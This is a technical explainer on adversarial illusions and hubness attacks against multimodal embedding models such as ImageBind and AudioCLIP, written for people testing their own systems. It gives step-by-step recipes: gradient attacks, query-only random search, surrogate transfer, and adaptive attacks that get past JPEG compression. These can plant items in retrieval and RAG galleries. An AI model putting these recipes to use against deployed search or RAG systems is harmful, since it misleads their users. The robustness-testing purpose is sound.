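# Cross-modal adversarial illusions and hubness attacks in joint embedding spaces

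## How images, sounds and text come to share one embedding space

A shared (or joint) embedding space is a vector space into which machine-learning models map different kinds of input, such as photographs, recordings and sentences, so that related things land close together. Text-to-image search, audio search and many systems that fetch material for a language model rely on such spaces because they can compare a sentence with a picture once both are vectors. However, an attacker who controls a picture or sound can move its vector a long way with changes that a person barely notices. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) uses the term adversarial illusion for an input altered so that its vector lies close to an unrelated concept chosen by the attacker. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) applies the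 same technique to search to produce adversarial hubs, single items that rank high for thousands of unrelated queries. Both attacks exploit the geometry of the space, which results from how the models are trained.

### Encoders, cosine similarity and contrastive training

An encoder is a model that turns an input into a vector of fixed length, the input's embedding. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more (1,024 in one common version of CLIP, the model described below), and no single number has a readable meaning. What matters is the direction in which the vector points. Search systems therefore compare embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

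cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The value that indicates unrelated inputs depends on the model and on the kinds of input compared. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2(1 − cos), so a database returns results in the same order whether it ranks by distance or by cosine similarity.

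Vectors of three numbers are enough to show how ranking works. Suppose a text encoder maps the query "a dog on a beach" to (2, 1, 2), and the gallery, the collection of stored items, holds three photographs. Every vector in this example has Euclidean length 3, so each cosine is the dot product divided by 9.

| Photograph | Embedding | Dot product with the query | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
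| Dog running on a beach | (2, 2, −1) | 4 | 0.44 |
| Dog asleep in a kitchen | (2, 1, −2) | 1 | 0.11 |
| Parked car | (1, 2, −2) | 0 | 0.00 |

The beach photograph ranks first with a score of 0.44, which is far below 1. The procedure doesn't check whether the top score is high in absolute terms. If someone altered the photograph of the car until its embedding became (2, 2, 1), it would score 8/9, or about 0.89, and rank first.

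Encoders acquire their sense of direction from matched pairs. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, OpenAI's pair of encoders for images and text, and trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. They first tried to make a model predict the exact words of each caption. That proved slow, so they set an easier task: given a batch of N images and N captions, find which caption belongs to which image. The two encoders embed everything in the batch, and training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs while it lowers that of the N² − N false ones. With CLIP's batch size of 32,768, each step compares more than a billion pairings. This is contrastive training, and its usual loss function has the name InfoNCE. For image embeddings xᵢ and caption embeddings yᵢ, all of length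 1, the image-to-text half of the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ) ]

and the text-to-image half has the same form with the roles exchanged. The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that the model assigns to the correct match. The temperature τ controls how sharply small differences in similarity count. Take the three cosines from the table. At τ = 1 the beach photograph receives a probability of only 42%. At τ = 0.07, the value from which CLIP's training started, it receives 99%, and CLIP's temperature fell further, to 0.01, as training went on.

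Subtracting the same amount from every similarity in this formula leaves the fraction unchanged, because the common factor cancels. Training therefore only pushes the true caption to score higher than its rivals. The image and its caption don't have to point in nearly the same direction, which leaves a wide margin between a typical correct match and a perfect one that an attacker can use.

A contrastively trained model can also classify images without further training. It embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and assigns an image to the class whose phrase has the nearest embedding. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model has seen no labeled examples from the test set. Many attack papers count an attack as successful when the model assigns the altered image to the class the attacker chose.

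### Adding sound: ImageBind and AudioCLIP

CLIP covers two modalities, or kinds of input. *ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023), from Meta's research laboratory, adds more by using images as the common reference. The model handles images and video, text, audio, depth maps, thermal images and motion-sensor readings. Its image and text encoders come from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and stay frozen. The developers trained a new encoder for each remaining modality to match images, using the same InfoNCE loss. For audio, they took videos from the AudioSet collection, turned two-second stretches of the soundtrack into spectrograms (pictures of loudness by frequency over time) and trained the encoder to place each spectrogram near the frames it accompanied. ImageBind's scores on ordinary image classification equal OpenCLIP's, as expected with frozen encoders.

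ImageBind can match recordings to text even though it was never trained on pairs of the two, an ability Girdhar and colleagues call emergent alignment. On ESC, a test with 50 kinds of environmental sound, it picked the right class name for 66.9% of the recordings. AudioCLIP, which had trained on sounds with text labels, reached 68.6%. In ImageBind, images link sounds to text. Training moves the sound of barking toward frames that show dogs, and captions about dogs already lie closer to those frames than other captions do. The effect grew by 4 percentage points for sound and 7 for depth when the developers used a larger image encoder, which fits this explanation.

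Geometry alone does not guarantee this result, though. In ImageBind, an image and its true caption have an average cosine of about 0.31, an angle of 72 degrees, and two embeddings that are each 72 degrees from a third could be as much as 144 degrees apart. Mainly the order of nearness carries over, and only imperfectly. Given a caption from the AudioCaps collection, ImageBind ranked the right clip first in 9.3% of cases, against 24.3% for a fully supervised specialist model.

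Guzhov, Raue and colleagues (2021), in *AudioCLIP*, started from a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet-50, an older type of vision network, and added an audio network of about 30 million parameters. They first kept CLIP frozen and trained only the audio network to align with it. Then they tuned all three encoders together on AudioSet, using video frames, soundtracks and class names, with a loss term for each pairing: text with image, text with sound, and image with sound. As a result, AudioCLIP no longer places images and sentences exactly where the original CLIP did, whereas ImageBind places them where OpenCLIP does. Someone who knows only the underlying CLIP model can therefore predict ImageBind's image and text embeddings more accurately than AudioCLIP's.

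ImageBind and AudioCLIP both trained directly on video frames paired with their soundtracks, according to the papers that introduced them. In the paper on illusions, Zhang and colleagues mistakenly say that the training data held no such pairs and so call the match between images and sounds emergent, which can mislead a tester. In ImageBind, the emergent matches are between modalities other than images, such as sound and text or depth and text. AudioCLIP has no emergent matches because it trained on every pairing of its three modalities.

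The distinction is visible in organic alignment, the average cosine similarity between inputs that really belong together, which any test needs as a baseline. On ImageBind, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.29 for photographs with their class labels, 0.21 for sounds with captions and 0.11 for sounds with class labels, so an attack on sound has a lower baseline to exceed. A tester should measure the baseline separately for each pair of modalities that a system compares.

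### The modality gap

These baselines look low partly because embeddings cluster by kind of input. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) named this the modality gap and defined it as the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. For CLIP, the two averages were 0.82 apart on 5,000 captioned photographs, where the maximum possible distance between two points is 2. In the three-number example above, the last coordinate creates the gap. It is positive for the query and negative for all the photographs, so any two photographs, dog or car, have a cosine of 0.89 with each other, while the query and its correct match have a cosine of only 0.44.

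The real figures are less extreme but have the same pattern. In the paper on hubs, Zhang and colleagues reported these averages for ImageBind:

| Inputs compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A random text and all other texts | 0.219 |
| A random image and other images | 0.292 |
| A random image and all texts | 0.014 |
| An image and its true caption | 0.311 |

A photograph is thus hardly closer to its own caption than to an arbitrary other photograph. Text-to-image search still works because all the images in a gallery are on the same side of the gap, which lowers their scores together and leaves the ranking largely intact. A fixed threshold is less reliable, because a score of 0.3 is typical both of a correct match between image and text and of two unrelated images. The low scores of true captions also make cross-modal attacks easier, since an altered image that reaches a cosine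 of 0.4 with a query will usually outrank the picture the user wanted.

Researchers disagree about what causes the gap between modalities. Liang and colleagues attributed it to how the encoders start out. Even before training, a neural network's outputs lie in a narrow cone (in an untrained ResNet, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99). Different random starting weights produce different cones, so two encoders begin apart. Contrastive training then fails to bring them together. When the researchers shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings toward each other by hand, the loss increased.

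Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, attribute more of the gap to the loss. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and fed both with altered views of the same handwritten digits, so that neither the data nor the initialization could cause a gap. At a temperature of 0.01, the embeddings separated almost at once. They argue that two independent encoders can trivially reduce the similarity of false pairs by moving one whole group of embeddings away from the other. Digits of 28 by 28 pixels are very different from web photographs, but the experiment shows that a gap can form without different starting cones. They also fine-tuned CLIP with a changed loss that draws some of the false pairs from within one modality. The gap shrank while retrieval stayed as good, so good retrieval apparently does not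 require the gap. Whichever account of its origin is right, the gap is a likely feature of any CLIP-style model trained at low temperature.

### Models in use in 2026

Newer embedding models often drop the separate encoders. They feed text and image fragments into a single vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) and read off one vector. *Chaos in the Text* (2026) says that GME, UniME, Qwen3-VL-Embedding and both versions of VLM2Vec now dominate the leaderboards for universal embedding. *Learning from Failures* (2026) presents the same shift as a response to CLIP's modality gap. Researchers usually evaluate these models on the MMEB benchmarks, which came with VLM2Vec.

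CLIP-family models are still in use, whatever their leaderboard rank. *Multimodal Data Curation Through Ranked Retrieval* (2026) uses ImageBind alongside a newer model, Omni-Embed-Nemotron-3B, although ImageBind's developers had called it a research prototype unfit for real applications. CLIP-style models also still outperform general multimodal language models at retrieval when the language models haven't been trained for it. *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings* (2025) found this for CLIP and its successor SigLIP2, and attributed the gap to the language models' strong bias toward text.

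Whether a single network removes the gap between modalities depends on its training. *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (2025) reports that a prompt alone did not close the gap in Qwen2-VL, but that the gap was smaller in Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which was trained on large amounts of video, image and text data. A smaller gap does not ensure a fair ranking. *Chaos in the Text* attributes distorted results in galleries that mix images and text to a bias toward one modality inside the model, not to the geometric gap. Testers can use ImageBind's four averages as an example of what to measure, but not as an estimate for newer single-network models.

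### From embeddings to search results and generated answers

A search system built on a shared space encodes every gallery item in advance, using the encoder for that item's modality, and stores the vectors in a vector database, which is designed to find near neighbors. When a query arrives, the system encodes it, ranks the items by the cosine similarity of their vectors to the query's, and returns the top k. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system then passes those items and the user's question to a generative model, which writes its answer from them. In multimodal RAG, some of the items are images or other non-text material. An item manipulated to reach the top k therefore also becomes part of the material the model uses to answer. Attackers can easily add items to galleries that accept public uploads, such as those of marketplaces and social media.

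Two measures, R@k and median rank, summarize the results of a test. For a planted item, R@k is the share of queries for which it appears in the top k results; for genuine items, R@k is the share of relevant items that appear in the top k. The median rank is the middle value of an item's positions over all queries, where 1 is the top result. If a planted image comes 1st, 1st, 3rd, 12th and 40th for five queries, its R@1 is 40%, its R@10 is 60% and its median rank is 3.

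A test has to report R@k for both the planted image and the genuine items. One planted image takes only one place in each result list, so it can come first for most queries while R@10 for genuine items hardly changes. An operator who watches only R@10 for genuine items will miss the attack. The test also needs a baseline from the clean system. On MS COCO, a standard set with 5,000 test images and 25,000 captions as queries, Zhang and colleagues found that unattacked ImageBind ranked the correct image first for 48.4% of captions and in the top ten for 81.0%, with a median rank of 2.

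### Perturbation budgets and attacker access

Researchers limit how much an attack can change any single pixel or audio value, because an attack that replaced the whole picture would prove little. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). The usual budget for images is 16/255, which means each color value can change by at most 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 6% of the range. In their audio tests of illusions, Zhang and colleagues altered the spectrogram for ImageBind and the raw waveform for AudioCLIP, so a budget of 0.05 limits different quantities in the two models, and the changes may not sound equally faint.

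Within the budget, the standard way to find a strong perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats a short loop:

1. Embed the current version of the input and compute its cosine similarity with the target embedding.
2. Calculate the gradient, which gives for every pixel or audio value the direction of change that would raise the similarity.
3. Move every value a small step in that direction.
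4. Cut back any change that exceeds ε. This is the "projection".

The attacks on ImageBind and AudioCLIP ran this loop for 7,500 rounds to make an illusion and 1,000 to make a hub. The target is the embedding of one chosen concept for an illusion and the average embedding of many queries for a hub.

Step 2 requires the encoder's weights. An attacker has them in the white-box setting, which is realistic wherever a system runs on a public model. Without the weights, an attacker can compute the perturbation on a surrogate encoder, an open model that may resemble the target, and hope that it transfers. Using several surrogates tends to work better than using one. If the target answers queries with embeddings or scores, the attacker can also search at random without gradients, keeping each change that raises the similarity. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 queries for this. A hybrid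 attack starts the random search from a perturbation made on surrogates.

Anyone testing their own system has its weights, or can often get those of the underlying model, and should start with white-box tests. Their results come closest to the worst case and do not depend on the encoder's identity staying secret.

Defenses need equally severe tests. Many defenses stop perturbations that were made without knowledge of them, but this is weak evidence that they work, because an attacker who learns of a defense can include it in the loop above. Such an attack is called adaptive. For example, JPEG compression discards fine detail of the kind that perturbations use. When Zhang and colleagues compressed each image before ImageBind embedded it, the success rate of their illusions in zero-shot classification fell from 100% to 5%. They then added an approximation of JPEG that gradients can pass through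 to the optimization, and made new illusions. These succeeded 88% of the time against the protected encoder and 72% of the time against the encoder without compression.

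## Measuring how far one input can be moved toward another concept

The basic white-box test of an encoder measures how close an attacker who has its weights can bring an ordinary input to an unrelated concept. Zhang and colleagues set it out in their paper on illusions, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. The figure it produces means little without the similarity of true matches on the same data, so the test measures both:

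1. Take a sample of inputs with known matches, for example photographs with their class labels, and record their organic alignment.
2. Shuffle the pairs so that each input receives a random target from the other modality, and record the average similarity of these false pairs. The attack starts from this value.
3. Optimize a perturbation for each input within the budget.
4. Record the similarity that the altered inputs reach, and how often the encoder now picks the target from all the candidates.

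For step 3, let f be the encoder for the input x, g the encoder for the target y, and δ the perturbation. Projected gradient descent searches for the δ that minimizes

L(δ) = 1 − cos(f(x + δ), g(y)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel or audio value i

ImageBind and AudioCLIP train with dot products, and a dot product equals the cosine multiplied by the lengths (norms) of both vectors. Zhang and colleagues leave out the norms because modalities that are not naturally aligned, such as audio and text in ImageBind, have different normalizations, so the lengths of their embeddings are not on a common scale. Leaving out the norms also prevents an optimizer from raising the score just by lengthening the embedding. Doubling the length would double the dot product without changing the embedding's rank in a cosine search.

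The researchers drew random samples of 100 items from four datasets. ImageNet contains photographs with class labels, which the researchers put into the phrase "A photo of a ...". AudioSet contains recordings with short labels, and AudioCaps contains recordings with full captions. The researchers cut regions out of images in LLVIP, a collection of ordinary and thermal images of street scenes, and labeled each region "Person" or "Street".

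Zhang and colleagues ran 7,500 iterations per illusion, although they write in the notes to their released code that fewer than 50 are enough to fool most models. The extra iterations mainly increase the alignment. At a budget of 16/255, illusions against ImageBind reached an alignment of 0.77 after 200 iterations and 0.96 after 7,500, and both versions fooled the classifier every time. A short attack is therefore enough to measure the success rate, but measuring how far an embedding can move requires a long one. According to the notes, the full image experiment takes 32 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

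### Results for photographs, recordings and thermal images

For photographs, each cell gives the average alignment and, in brackets, how often the encoder picked the true label (first row) or the random target label (all other rows).

| Condition | ImageBind | AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| True label, image unchanged | 0.288 (67%) | 0.145 (27%) |
| Random target, image unchanged | 0.089 (0%) | 0.067 (1%) |
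| Budget 1/255 | 0.574 (93%) | 0.356 (90%) |
| Budget 4/255 | 0.868 (100%) | 0.651 (100%) |
| Budget 8/255 | 0.924 (100%) | 0.732 (100%) |
| Budget 16/255 | 0.955 (100%) | 0.784 (100%) |
| Budget 32/255 | 0.969 (100%) | 0.807 (100%) |

A change of one step in 255 produces twice the alignment of a true pair. Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024) obtained similar figures in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, where they reran the attack on ImageBind with 3,000 iterations to move 100 ImageNet photographs toward the single text "A huge tiger". Alignment was 0.55 at 1/255 and 0.93 at 16/255.

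In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) remeasured the ImageBind illusions that Zhang's team had released and found an average similarity to the target of only 0.72. This is not a replication, because they made no new illusions. A shorter optimization may explain the lower value, since Zhang and colleagues reached 0.77 after 200 iterations. A comparison between two results needs to account for the number of iterations as well as the budget.

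For recordings, the altered sound serves as the query and the encoder picks the nearest label (AudioSet) or caption (AudioCaps):

| Condition | ImageBind, labels | ImageBind, captions | AudioCLIP, labels | AudioCLIP, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True match, sound unchanged | 0.109 (23%) | 0.214 (13%) | no figure | no figure |
| Random target, sound unchanged | 0.011 (1%) | 0.025 (0%) | 0.051 (0%) | 0.083 (0%) |
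| Budget 0.005 | 0.109 (13%) | 0.126 (1%) | 0.344 (93%) | 0.414 (90%) |
| Budget 0.01 | 0.277 (67%) | 0.332 (48%) | 0.362 (98%) | 0.442 (95%) |
| Budget 0.05 | 0.776 (100%) | 0.864 (99%) | 0.398 (99%) | 0.473 (99%) |
| Budget 0.5 | 0.913 (100%) | 0.958 (99%) | 0.414 (99%) | 0.487 (99%) |

Attacks on ImageBind achieve little alignment at the smallest budget but almost complete alignment at larger ones. AudioCLIP is misled even at the smallest budget, but a budget a hundred times larger raises its alignment by only 0.07. Something other than the budget seems to limit it. Dou and colleagues found no such limit. They report an alignment of 0.76 for AudioCLIP on AudioCaps at a budget of 0.05 and 0.94 at 0.5. These are almost exactly their figures for ImageBind, which is surprising because the two encoders take sound in different forms. It is therefore unclear how much alignment an attack can reach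 with sounds on AudioCLIP, although both groups found the encoder easy to mislead.

Thermal images moved least. Their organic alignment on ImageBind is 0.076, and illusions reached 0.068 at 1/255, 0.165 at 4/255 and 0.421 at 16/255. Every attack succeeded from 8/255 upward, but LLVIP has only two labels, so any ordinary misclassification also counts as a success. Unchanged thermal images already matched the wrong label 32% of the time.

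Zhang and colleagues offer two conjectures about why thermal images resist more. Thermal images start with lower alignment to their targets (0.053, against 0.089 for photographs), which may indicate that they are less susceptible. They also have one channel where color photographs have three, which leaves fewer values to alter. Neither conjecture seems sufficient to explain the difference. ImageBind's recordings start even lower, at 0.011, but reach 0.78. Thermal illusions at 16/255 also remain below the alignment that photographs reach at 1/255, and having three times as many channels can hardly explain a sixteenfold difference in budget. Thermal images do not resist more when the illusions are measured relative to each modality's organic alignment. At 16/255, the false match is 5.6 times as strong as a true one for thermal images, compared with 3.3 times for photographs.

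### Why a false match can be closer than a true one

An altered image can be closer to a text than any genuine picture of what the text describes. In the ImageBind test, a photograph is on average about 73 degrees from its own label, while an illusion with a perturbation limit of 16/255 is on average about 17 degrees from an unrelated label. This gap is so large relative to the standard deviation among the true pairs (0.05 in cosine similarity) that individual cases are very unlikely to overlap.

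An adversarial image can be closer to a target text than a real matching photograph is, because real pairs are only weakly aligned. Training only rewards ranking the true caption first. The encoder must also fit millions of pairs with one set of weights, so it can't bring each pair as close as possible. An attacker optimizes a single pair and can change every pixel to do so. The perturbation moves the image's embedding across the modality gap into the region where text embeddings lie, which ordinary photographs do not reach.

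The attack also produces false matches more reliably than the model finds true ones. ImageBind retrieved the original caption for only 13% of unchanged AudioCaps recordings, but it retrieved the attacker's chosen caption for 99% of the altered ones.

The finding doesn't always hold at the smallest budgets. With ImageBind, recordings at a budget of 0.005 only equaled the organic alignment with labels and fell short of it with captions. Thermal images at 1/255 also fell short. Zhang and colleagues don't report organic alignment for AudioCLIP's sounds, so their tables can't show whether the false matches are closer than the true ones. A tester who uses AudioCLIP has to measure that baseline first.

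### Choosing the budget

The customary 16/255 is a poor choice for comparing encoders or defenses. Every attack on photographs succeeds at that budget, and even at 4/255, so two systems of different strength would both score zero. Testing only at small budgets, such as 2/255, however, can make an encoder look safer than it is. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes targeted attacks on LLaVA, a language model that receives images through a CLIP encoder. The attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time with the original encoder. Versions of CLIP trained to withstand perturbations resisted some attacks at small budgets, but most attacks succeeded again at 8/255. It is better to test at several budgets, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, and report the whole curve.

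Audio has no such common scale. Attacks with a budget of 0.005 fooled AudioCLIP's label classifier in 93% of cases and ImageBind's in 13%, but the budget applies to a waveform in one model and a spectrogram in the other, so these rates are little help in judging which model is stronger. Testers should choose audio budgets by listening to the altered recordings, ideally with listeners who don't know which ones were altered. Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) made a similar check on video in *Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval*, where 17 experts judged 43 groups of videos for visible traces of the attack.

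### Choosing the baseline

A cosine similarity of 0.42 would be a strong result for an image aimed at a text, but an image aimed at another image can score that high before it is perturbed. Dou and colleagues show this with a variant of the attack that they call CrossFire, which first turns the target text into a picture with an image generator and then moves the input toward that picture. Before any perturbation, the ImageNet photographs had an average similarity of 0.03 to the text "A huge tiger" and 0.42 to the generated tiger. A real photograph of a tiger scored 0.29 with the text and 0.67 with the generated picture. An attack that reaches 0.64 would therefore score far above the real photograph if the target is the text, but slightly below it if the target is the generated picture.

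A table in Akbarian and colleagues' paper lists a similarity of 1 between clean images and their "original label", but the paper's discussion describes the same measure as similarity to the clean image's own embedding. In ImageBind, the similarity between an image and a text never naturally comes close to 1. A reader who took the measure for alignment with text would badly misjudge how well a repaired image matches its caption.

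In a search system, an altered item must score higher than the best item already in the gallery to rank first. Tian and colleagues express this as a retrieval boundary, a sphere around the query whose radius is the distance to the nearest existing video. An altered video ranks first if it falls inside the sphere. The better the existing match, the smaller the sphere and the harder the attack. If the gallery has only poor matches, a modest similarity is enough. Besides the average organic alignment, a tester should therefore record the current top result's score for every target query, and the score at rank k if the system passes on k items.

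### Choosing the targets

Zhang and colleagues gave each input its own random target, whereas Dou and colleagues used one target text per modality for all inputs. Random targets give a fairer average over concepts, while a single target makes runs easier to compare, though the result may depend on how easy that concept is to reach. With one run per pair, neither design can distinguish a target that is hard to reach from an input that is hard to move. Testing ten inputs against each of ten targets would take the same 100 runs and measure both effects.

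Attackers may also want to target several queries at once. Tian and colleagues moved a video toward several related queries together, so it had to enter the region where all their retrieval boundaries overlap. Summing the similarities gives each query equal weight, even one that the video already satisfies. They instead used an exponential loss, exp(−S) for a similarity S, whose gradient is larger for queries that are still far from the video. All their targets suited the video's real content, because they assumed a careful attacker would avoid placing, for example, a cooking video in the results for a sports query. Their results therefore concern promotion within a subject and do not establish that a video can be moved to an arbitrary concept.

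### Why generation needs more alignment than classification

A classifier only ranks labels by score, so an illusion can fool it with a low score for the target label if the other labels score lower. Zhang and colleagues attacked ImageBind using only queries and stopped each attack as soon as the classifier chose the target. These illusions succeeded 98% of the time, with an average alignment of 0.26, slightly below the organic alignment of 0.29. But an image generator given the same embeddings never produced an image whose most likely class was the target. More queries raised the alignment to 0.37 and the generator's success rate to 38%, compared with 64% for white-box illusions at 16/255.

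Geometry explains much of this difference. A generator uses the whole embedding, including the part perpendicular to the target. For an embedding of length 1 with cosine c to the target, that part has length √(1 − c²). This length falls from 0.97 at c = 0.26, where nearly all of the vector still carries other content, to about 0.3 at c = 0.96.

High alignment with a text does not guarantee the intended output. In tests by Dou and colleagues, illusions aligned directly with the text "A huge tiger" reached an alignment of 0.93 but led to tiger images only 51% of the time. CrossFire, which aligns the input with a picture generated from the text, succeeded 98% of the time. Dou and colleagues attribute this advantage to the modality gap, since an embedding close to a picture of a tiger is also closer to real photographs of tigers. Results also vary with the target text. For "A dog is playing ball",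 direct illusions reached an alignment of 0.94, but only 26% of the generated images showed both the dog and the ball.

A tester should therefore measure success on the component that the system uses, and make sure that this component receives the attacked embedding. Zhang and colleagues also gave their illusions to an independent image classifier, which assigned 77% of them their original label and none of them the target. This result confirms that the pictures still show what they showed before, which is a useful check to run with a separate classifier, but it doesn't mean that the attack failed.

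### What 100 examples can establish

One hundred items are more than enough to compare the averages. Even at 1/255, where illusions vary most, the standard deviation is 0.15, so the standard error is 0.015, while the averages for false and true matches differ by 0.29.

Success rates are less precise. If an attack succeeds 93 times in 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97%, so the difference between 93% for ImageBind and 90% for AudioCLIP at 1/255 is too small to establish which encoder is weaker. Even an attack that succeeds 100 times in 100 could have a true failure rate of up to about 3.6%. That hardly matters to an attacker. But if a defense stops all 100 attacks, up to about 3.6% of attacks could still succeed, and an attacker who can upload thousands of images may need only one to get through. Claims about a defense therefore need a larger sample than claims about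 an attack.

A tester should draw the sample from the system's own gallery, because results on a hundred ImageNet photographs are weak evidence about scanned invoices or medical images. Using more ImageNet photographs would not fix this. Zhang and colleagues warn in the notes to their code that numerical instability may make their exact figures impossible to reproduce, so small differences from the published tables are no cause for concern.

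### Later encoders, video and other modalities

Larger tests of newer encoders measure how easily an attack can move an input's embedding away from its correct class, not how close it can move it to a chosen concept. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested ImageBind together with LanguageBind, which aligns every modality directly with text, and UniBind, which compares inputs with class centers built from language-model descriptions. It used 1,000 to 2,000 items per dataset and AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. It measured how often the encoder still chose the correct class, so any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker.

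At 2/255, ImageBind's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 3.0% on ImageNet and from 57.1% to 6.9% on environmental sounds. LanguageBind's accuracy on the video collection MSR-VTT fell from 43.6% to 0.6%. *RLBind* (Lu, 2025) reports a similar fall for LanguageBind on MSR-VTT, from 42.7% to 1.2%. UniBind kept 17.0% accuracy on MSR-VTT but lost all its accuracy on three-dimensional point clouds. Video does not appear to be safer than still images in general, and the differences between models are as large as those between modalities.

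If having a single channel protected thermal images, it should have protected them in both models that Liao and colleagues tested. But at a budget of 8/255, ImageBind still classified 15.4% of them correctly and UniBind only 0.2%. The ImageBind result also conflicts with the earlier test, in which every thermal illusion against ImageBind succeeded at the same budget. With only two classes, every misclassified image lands in the other class, so accuracy and attack success should add up to 100%, and chance can't explain a gap this large in a sample of 100. The samples and class descriptions differed, but a likely reason is that the earlier test used a stronger attack, with 7,500 iterations that directly optimized the cosine similarity. Liao and colleagues applied only two methods from a standard suite to thermal images, and the accuracy that remained may show only that those attacks stopped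 too early.

None of these later studies measured targeted alignment on the single-network embedding models that now lead the benchmarks. An operator of such a model has to run the test on it, starting by measuring its organic alignment.

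## Testing an encoder whose weights are not available

Many search systems get their embeddings from a provider that keeps the encoder's weights private, so a tester can't compute the gradients that the white-box attack needs. In their paper on illusions, Zhang and colleagues describe three methods that work without those gradients. The transfer method needs the fewest queries, because the tester makes the images using surrogate encoders and submits only the finished ones. The query method needs no surrogate, but the tester must send the target encoder thousands of slightly different versions of each image. The hybrid method needs both surrogates and queries, although a good starting image from the surrogates can reduce the number of queries.

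### Transfer from surrogate encoders

With K surrogates, the attack minimizes the average of their white-box losses:

L(δ) = (1/K) Σₖ [1 − cos(fₖ(x + δ), gₖ(y))]

Each surrogate embeds the altered image and the target with its own encoders, fₖ and gₖ, so the surrogates can produce vectors of different lengths. Zhang and colleagues used two OpenCLIP models as surrogates, a ResNet-50 and a ViT (vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches). They ran 300 iterations at a budget of 16/255, switching between surrogates from one iteration to the next. Each cell shows the share of illusions that the target encoder assigned to the attacker's label.

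| Surrogate | ImageBind | OpenCLIP ViT | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| ViT and ResNet-50 together | 100% | 100% (white-box) | 90% | 100% (white-box) |

Illusions transferred almost perfectly between related encoders and hardly ever between unrelated ones. ImageBind contains a frozen ViT from OpenCLIP, and AudioCLIP started from CLIP's ResNet-50. A perturbation depends on how one set of weights responds to tiny pixel changes, and a model with nearly the same weights responds in nearly the same way. Zhang and colleagues identify their first surrogate only as OpenCLIP's ViT version. If it is the same network ImageBind uses, both models compute the same image embedding, and the 100% transfer result is actually a white-box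 result.

Related encoders in this table also share an architecture, so the percentages alone can't separate the two explanations, but a comparison of two AudioCLIP checkpoints can. Illusions transferred to a partially trained checkpoint but not to the fully trained one. Both have the same architecture, so a shared architecture is not enough for transfer. AudioCLIP's developers provide the partially trained checkpoint for compatibility with CLIP, and its embedding space is presumably still close to CLIP's. The 88% and 90% in the AudioCLIP column apply only to this checkpoint.

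The ensemble succeeded on both targets, but it contained a relative of each, so the table can't show how well an ensemble works on an unrelated encoder. Surrogates from the target's own family are the right choice for estimating the worst case, but they don't show what an attacker who doesn't know that family could do. To estimate that, the tester has to leave out every surrogate that shares a parent with the target.

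*Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also tested transfer among the same four encoder families, at 8/255, and found no effect of ancestry. Between 25% and 35% of ordinary illusions succeeded for every pair, related or not. Illusions made on the OpenCLIP ViT fooled ImageBind 30% of the time, while direct attacks on ImageBind succeeded 77% of the time there. The two rates should have been close if ImageBind contained that ViT, so the surrogate was probably a different checkpoint. This would explain the low rate between relatives, but not why unrelated encoders did so much better here, at half the budget, than in the first table. Until someone repeats both tests under the same conditions, a tester should record the exact checkpoint of each surrogate, since a name such as "OpenCLIP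 ViT" covers many sets of weights.

### Searching through queries

For services that return embeddings, Zhang and colleagues adapted Square Attack, a random search that tries changes in square regions of the image:

1. Embed the target text once, then add a random pattern within the budget to the image and embed the result.
2. Choose a random square in the image and replace the perturbation there with new values at the edge of the budget.
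3. Embed the new version and calculate its loss.
4. Keep the change if the loss fell, and otherwise discard it. Repeat with squares that gradually become smaller.

The loss could simply be the negative of the similarity to the target. The search works better, however, if the attacker also knows other labels that the classifier might choose. For a set N of labels that describe neither the image nor the target, the contrastive loss is

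L(δ) = −cos(f(x + δ), g(y)) + log Σₙ exp(cos(f(x + δ), g(n))), with n running over N

Suppose a change raises the similarity to the target from 0.20 to 0.22 but raises the similarity to the only other label from 0.28 to 0.33. A search based on the target alone would keep this change, but the search based on the contrastive loss rejects it because the loss rises from 0.08 to 0.11. The formula in the paper has a minus sign before the logarithm, which contradicts the paper's description. With that sign, the search would favor changes that increase similarity to the wrong labels, so this term is worth checking first when implementing the attack from the paper.

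The loss also has no temperature. Cosines between an image and a set of labels differ by only a few tenths, so their exponentials are nearly equal. With hundreds of labels, the second term therefore mostly lowers the average similarity and gives little extra weight to the label that competes most strongly with the target. If the search stalls, a tester could divide the similarities in the second term by a small temperature, as CLIP's training loss does.

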